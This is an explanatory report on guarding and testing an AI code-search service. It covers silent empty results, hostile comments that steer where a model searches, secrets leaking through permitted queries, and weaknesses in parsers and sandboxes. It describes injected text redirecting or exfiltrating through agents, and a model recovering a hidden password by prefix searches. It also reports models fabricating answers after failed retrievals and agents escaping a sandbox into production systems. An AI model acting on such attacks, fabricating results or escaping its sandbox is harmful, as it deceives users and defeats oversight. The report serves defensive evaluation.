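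An empty result looks the same to the customer whether the query works or not, but how much it should reassure them depends on how often the query finds the flaw when it is present. Suppose one in ten repositories has a certain flaw. If a query finds the flaw in 95% of the repositories that have it, an empty result lowers the chance that it is there from 10% to about 0.6%. If the query finds it in only half of them, the chance is still about 5%. The query with `code` in place of `name` never finds it, so the chance remains 10%.

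A scan can report success without examining any files. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half vulnerable and half repaired. All 20,000 runs reported success, including 113 that scanned no files. After they excluded four of the 113 for contradictory labels, 70 of the remaining 109 runs were on snapshots with a known vulnerability.

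Models often pass this kind of mistake on to the user. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that agents use as tools. One service found 28,417 people when the job level was `vp` but returned none, with no error message, when it was `vice_president`. The twelve models tested noticed such failures in 12% of cases and never repaired them. In 41% of cases, they told the user that something did not exist when it did. Listing the permitted values in the tool's schema reduced the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. A code-search form can also list the permitted values for fields that have only a few.

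Returning an explicit error prevents fabrication much better than returning an empty answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that always failed. The model never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error. It did invent one 8.1% of the time when the tool reported success but returned no data, and 45.3% of the time when the data was blacked out. Across all types of failure, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the model had to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

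The company's service should therefore never return a bare empty list. For the faulty query above, it could return this:

`0 matches. Parsed 1,140 of 1,151 files. Sink: 0 calls. Source: 212 calls.`

The zero beside the sink shows where the mistake is. If the parser read none or only a small share of the files, the service should return an error.

### How text in the repository can redirect a search

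A malicious comment can mislead the model without making it write forbidden code. An attacker could write that an outside firm has already audited the payment system and that the remaining problems are all in an old reporting folder. The model might then search only that folder. Each query would be harmless and use little compute, and limiting a search to one folder is normally good practice, so no guard would block it.

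There seems to be no published test of this exact attack on a code-search service, but several studies come close. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added comments to source files that listed, for example, which functions call the one below. The rate at which the coding agent Codex followed links between related pieces of code then rose from 0.15–0.18 to 0.21–0.24. These comments were true and meant to help, but the result shows that comments can change where an agent looks.

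Evidence on whether hostile text misleads models is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research on models that review code for security. In one study, misleading descriptions of code changes caused automated reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. In another, with 100 samples, hostile comments had no significant effect on the strongest models. Both studies measured the models' verdicts on code, not where the models chose to search.

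Ordinary code can also mislead an agent, even if it contains no instructions. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against attackers who use agents to find vulnerabilities. It adds decoys to a project, which are harmless pieces of code that look vulnerable and are very hard to prove safe. The defense works because checking a suspicion took an agent about 11 times as long as forming one. Across 33 open-source projects and five models, agents spent 31% to 51% of their output tokens on decoys and found 39% to 60% fewer real vulnerabilities. Warning an agent about the decoys helped only partly, since a warned agent still found 37% fewer real vulnerabilities with decoys in the project than without them. An attacker with access to a repository could presumably use similar decoys against an honest audit.

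Models also look in the wrong places on their own. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) reports that coding agents came across the relevant security safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs.

The best protection is probably a fixed set of searches that the service always runs over the whole repository. A misled model could then waste its own queries, but it couldn't stop the standard ones. The service should also record which folders the model's searches covered, so that an analyst can spot any they missed.

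### Permitted searches can reveal secrets

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in source code, and looking for them is an ordinary security search:

`cpg.call.name("setPassword").argument.isLiteral.code.l`

This query lists the fixed text that the program passes to `setPassword`. If the search succeeds, its results are passwords, which go into the model's prompt and perhaps into the final answer and the service's logs. If another company runs the model, they also go to that company's servers. Limiting the model to one customer's repository doesn't prevent this, because the passwords are in that repository. Cutting off the container's network doesn't prevent it either, because the service has to send the results out.

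The closest measurement is in *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), which tested agents with much wider access. The paper tested instructions hidden in README files, which agents read when they install software. Some of these instructions got agents to leak private files from the user's computer, succeeding up to 85% of the time on one commercial agent. No comparable figure seems to exist for a tool that only searches code, where the rate could be much lower.

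A model could work out a secret value even if the service hid it and returned only the file and line of each match. It could search for text that begins with certain characters and check whether anything matches. Each search can rule out half of the possible characters at one position, so a 20-character password made of letters and digits would take about 120 searches. It is safer to scan for secrets and replace them with placeholders before building the graph, since no query can then match the original values. The scan will miss some secrets, so the logs need protection too.

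### Flaws beneath every guard

The guards examine queries, but the engine's parser also reads the repository's files before the model writes anything. Strangers may have written some of those files. If a specially made file can crash the parser or take control of it, no check on queries can prevent that.

Isolation limits the damage, but it can also fail, because a sandbox can have flaws that a model can find. Zhang and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which agents in an internal evaluation found and exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve a code-search service, and nobody seems to have measured attacks through the parsers of code-search engines.

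Even a correct query can't find code that the engine failed to parse, and ordinary parsing failures are well documented. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 79% of the Semgrep runs with usable labels produced at least one warning, usually because Semgrep could not parse part of the code. In about 19%, a rule ran out of time.

The parser can also misread code. The XML library libxml2, written in C, has a variable named `delete`. In C++, `delete` is a command that frees memory, so a Semgrep rule meant for C++ treated assignments to the variable as if they freed memory and raised eight false alarms.

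The step that prepares the code for the engine can fail too. CodeQL often has to monitor a project's compilation, and Tang and colleagues used a script to start the compiler. The script skipped this step if the repository already contained a compiled file. In a small test, adding one such file stopped the compiler from running, and the script still finished without an error. Someone might be able to hide code from a similar setup just by adding a compiled file.

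### How to test the guards

The company can test most of its system with a collection of queries and a few repositories whose flaws it already knows:

| Test | What to run | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | useful queries written by people | the share that the guards refuse |
| Bad queries accepted | queries that write files, open connections or run too long | how many succeed |
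| Recall | searches for planted flaws | the share found, with and without the cap |

Joern's sample queries are a good start for the false-rejection test because they include legitimate queries that the guards might wrongly reject, such as searches for `exec` and a query that imports an XML parser. The rest should be the analysts' own queries. The engineers should set some of them aside while adjusting the guards, so that the final test uses queries the guards weren't adjusted for.

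A small collection can make the rate of false rejections look lower than it is. If the guards refuse none of 100 queries, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate has a 5% chance of producing no refusals. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 queries with no refusals. These estimates hold only if the queries are typical of those the service will receive.

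For bad queries, the test should check what happened to the machine, not just whether an error message appeared. If the query tries to write a file, the test should look for the file. The test set should include every earlier failure of the filter. It also helps to pair each bad query, such as `cpg.method.name #> outFile`, with a nearly identical harmless one, such as `cpg.method.name.l`, to check that the filter isn't so crude that it refuses both.

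The engineers should also test each layer with the earlier ones switched off, on a machine with no customer data. Otherwise the allowlist may stop every bad query before it reaches the container, and nobody would notice if the container's write protection didn't work. Blocking every known attack is little evidence that the layers will block new ones, and the same limit applies to STELP's perfect score.

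The engineers can measure recall by planting flaws in a copy of a repository and counting how many a search returns. Suppose they plant 20 dangerous process launches, and the search returns 16 without a cap but only six with the usual cap of 150 results. The query or the engine missed four, and the cap cut another ten. Rewriting the query might recover the four but wouldn't necessarily help with the ten.

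Some of the planted launches should use `ProcessBuilder`, some should pass data through several files, and a few should be in folders that come last alphabetically. A search should get credit only for returning the planted line. Tang and colleagues examined 620 findings by the code analyser Infer that had counted towards its score, and only two were on a line that the repair had changed.

The test also needs repaired copies of the code, because a query that flags everything will find every planted flaw. CodeQL's 2026 release gave a warning in the relevant files for 21% of vulnerable snapshots, up from 7% with the 2021 release. The percentages were the same for repaired snapshots, so the newer release was no better at telling the two apart.

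Planted flaws can be too easy to find. Tang and colleagues copied three faulty functions from Nagios, a program that monitors computer systems, into a test project and planted a simple error of the same general kind beside them. A CodeQL query found the planted error but none of the three real ones. In the real code, the bad value came from another function, and CodeQL's library did not trace it back to that function. Old bugs from real projects therefore make better tests than invented examples.

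A model can write some of the tests itself. In the system by Nazari and colleagues, the model writes short programs that a query should match before it writes the query. In one example, a programmer wanted to find places where Java code compares two arrays with `equals`, which doesn't compare their contents. The model wrote a program with three such comparisons and then a valid query that found none of them, because the query required both arrays to have the type `int[]` and one of them had the type `Object[]`. The system then ran another query that printed the types of the compared values, and the model used the output to correct its mistake. In Nazari and colleagues' evaluation, these self-tests contributed more to the system's performance than any other part. However, a model that misunderstands the question may make the same mistake in the test.

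The service could also plant a known match in every customer's graph. If a search for process launches doesn't return the planted match, the search has failed. If it does, the service removes the match before showing the results. This wouldn't work for searches limited to one folder. It also wouldn't detect that the parser had failed on the customer's own files, so the service still needs to count the files it parsed.

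All these tests need repeating when the model, guards or engine changes. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 114 CodeQL versions in which later versions missed 21 known vulnerabilities that earlier ones had detected.

### A worked example with CodeQL

*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, in which two coding agents changed CodeQL queries to stop false alarms, is also a useful model for such tests. It checked both whether the changed queries raised fewer false alarms and whether they still found real problems, because it is easy to reduce false alarms if the query can miss real problems too.

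They took ten CodeQL queries for Java and chose five false alarms from each, which made 50 tasks for each agent, Codex and Claude Code. The researchers then tested each changed query in three steps:

1. They checked that it compiled, and rejected changes that merely excluded the file, line or project of the false alarm.
2. They ran it on the same project to see whether the false alarm was gone.
3. They ran it on the full collection of projects to see whether it had lost any true positives, the results that pointed to known vulnerabilities.

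Without guidance, each agent succeeded in 14 of the 50 tasks. With the researchers' own refinements as templates, Codex succeeded in 28 and Claude Code in 31. But a success meant only that the query compiled and the false alarm disappeared. The study doesn't report how many true positives the agents' queries lost.

The third step couldn't have detected many losses anyway. The original ten queries found only 7 of 81 known vulnerabilities, which produced 56 true positives. Of these, 53 came from the query for unsafe file paths and three from the query for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script ends up in a web page. The other eight queries had no true positives to lose, so 40 of the 50 tasks could not fail the check. Only 11 of the 59 successes with guidance involved the two queries that could show a loss. A company that copies this method should first make sure every query has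 several known flaws to find, and plant some where it doesn't.

The researchers did report losses for their own refinements, which kept 49 of the 56 results that pointed to real vulnerabilities. Some of the seven losses came from a seemingly sensible rule that ignored tests, examples and other code that doesn't run in the finished product.

These refinements removed 82% of the 500 false alarms that the researchers had studied to develop them, but only 16% of the results in the full collection. The guards therefore also need testing on queries that were not used to design them.

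### Asking a person or another model

A person can read the query and judge whether it answers the question, as three experts did in *LLMxCPG*, but this takes time and skill, and the experts did not always agree. On the 25 queries from correctly classified samples, their agreement score was 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to judge a query and the model writes 50 for one question. Judging them all would take over four hours. The analyst could reasonably read only the final query and any that returned nothing, but might then miss a mistake in an early query that misdirected the whole search.

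A second model is much cheaper, but adding one may not help. Zhu and colleagues tested a model that judged whether a database query and its result matched the user's question. It improved accuracy when it had the official definitions of the data fields and when the feedback for corrections included the query's results. Extra checking alone had no consistent benefit. For code search, the judge would need at least the documentation for each step in the query and the number of matches for each part. It could then detect that `code` was the wrong step and that the sink had matched nothing.

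A second model may also accept reassuring results too readily. Liu and Gao asked models to check C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Notes that falsely claimed a necessary safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely claimed a check was missing did much less harm because the models looked for the check and found it. An empty search result is also reassuring, so the second model may well accept it without looking further.

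Liu and Gao had some success making the model verify each note against the code in a separate call. With false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. Another model gained half as much, which could have been due to chance. The method needs an extra call for every claim, so a question with 50 searches could need at least 50 more calls.

If both models read the same malicious comment, it may mislead both. The judge should therefore receive the customer's question, the query and the match counts, but no comments from the repository. The company can test the judge by giving it queries known to be wrong, including the one with `code` in place of `name`, and counting how many it approves.
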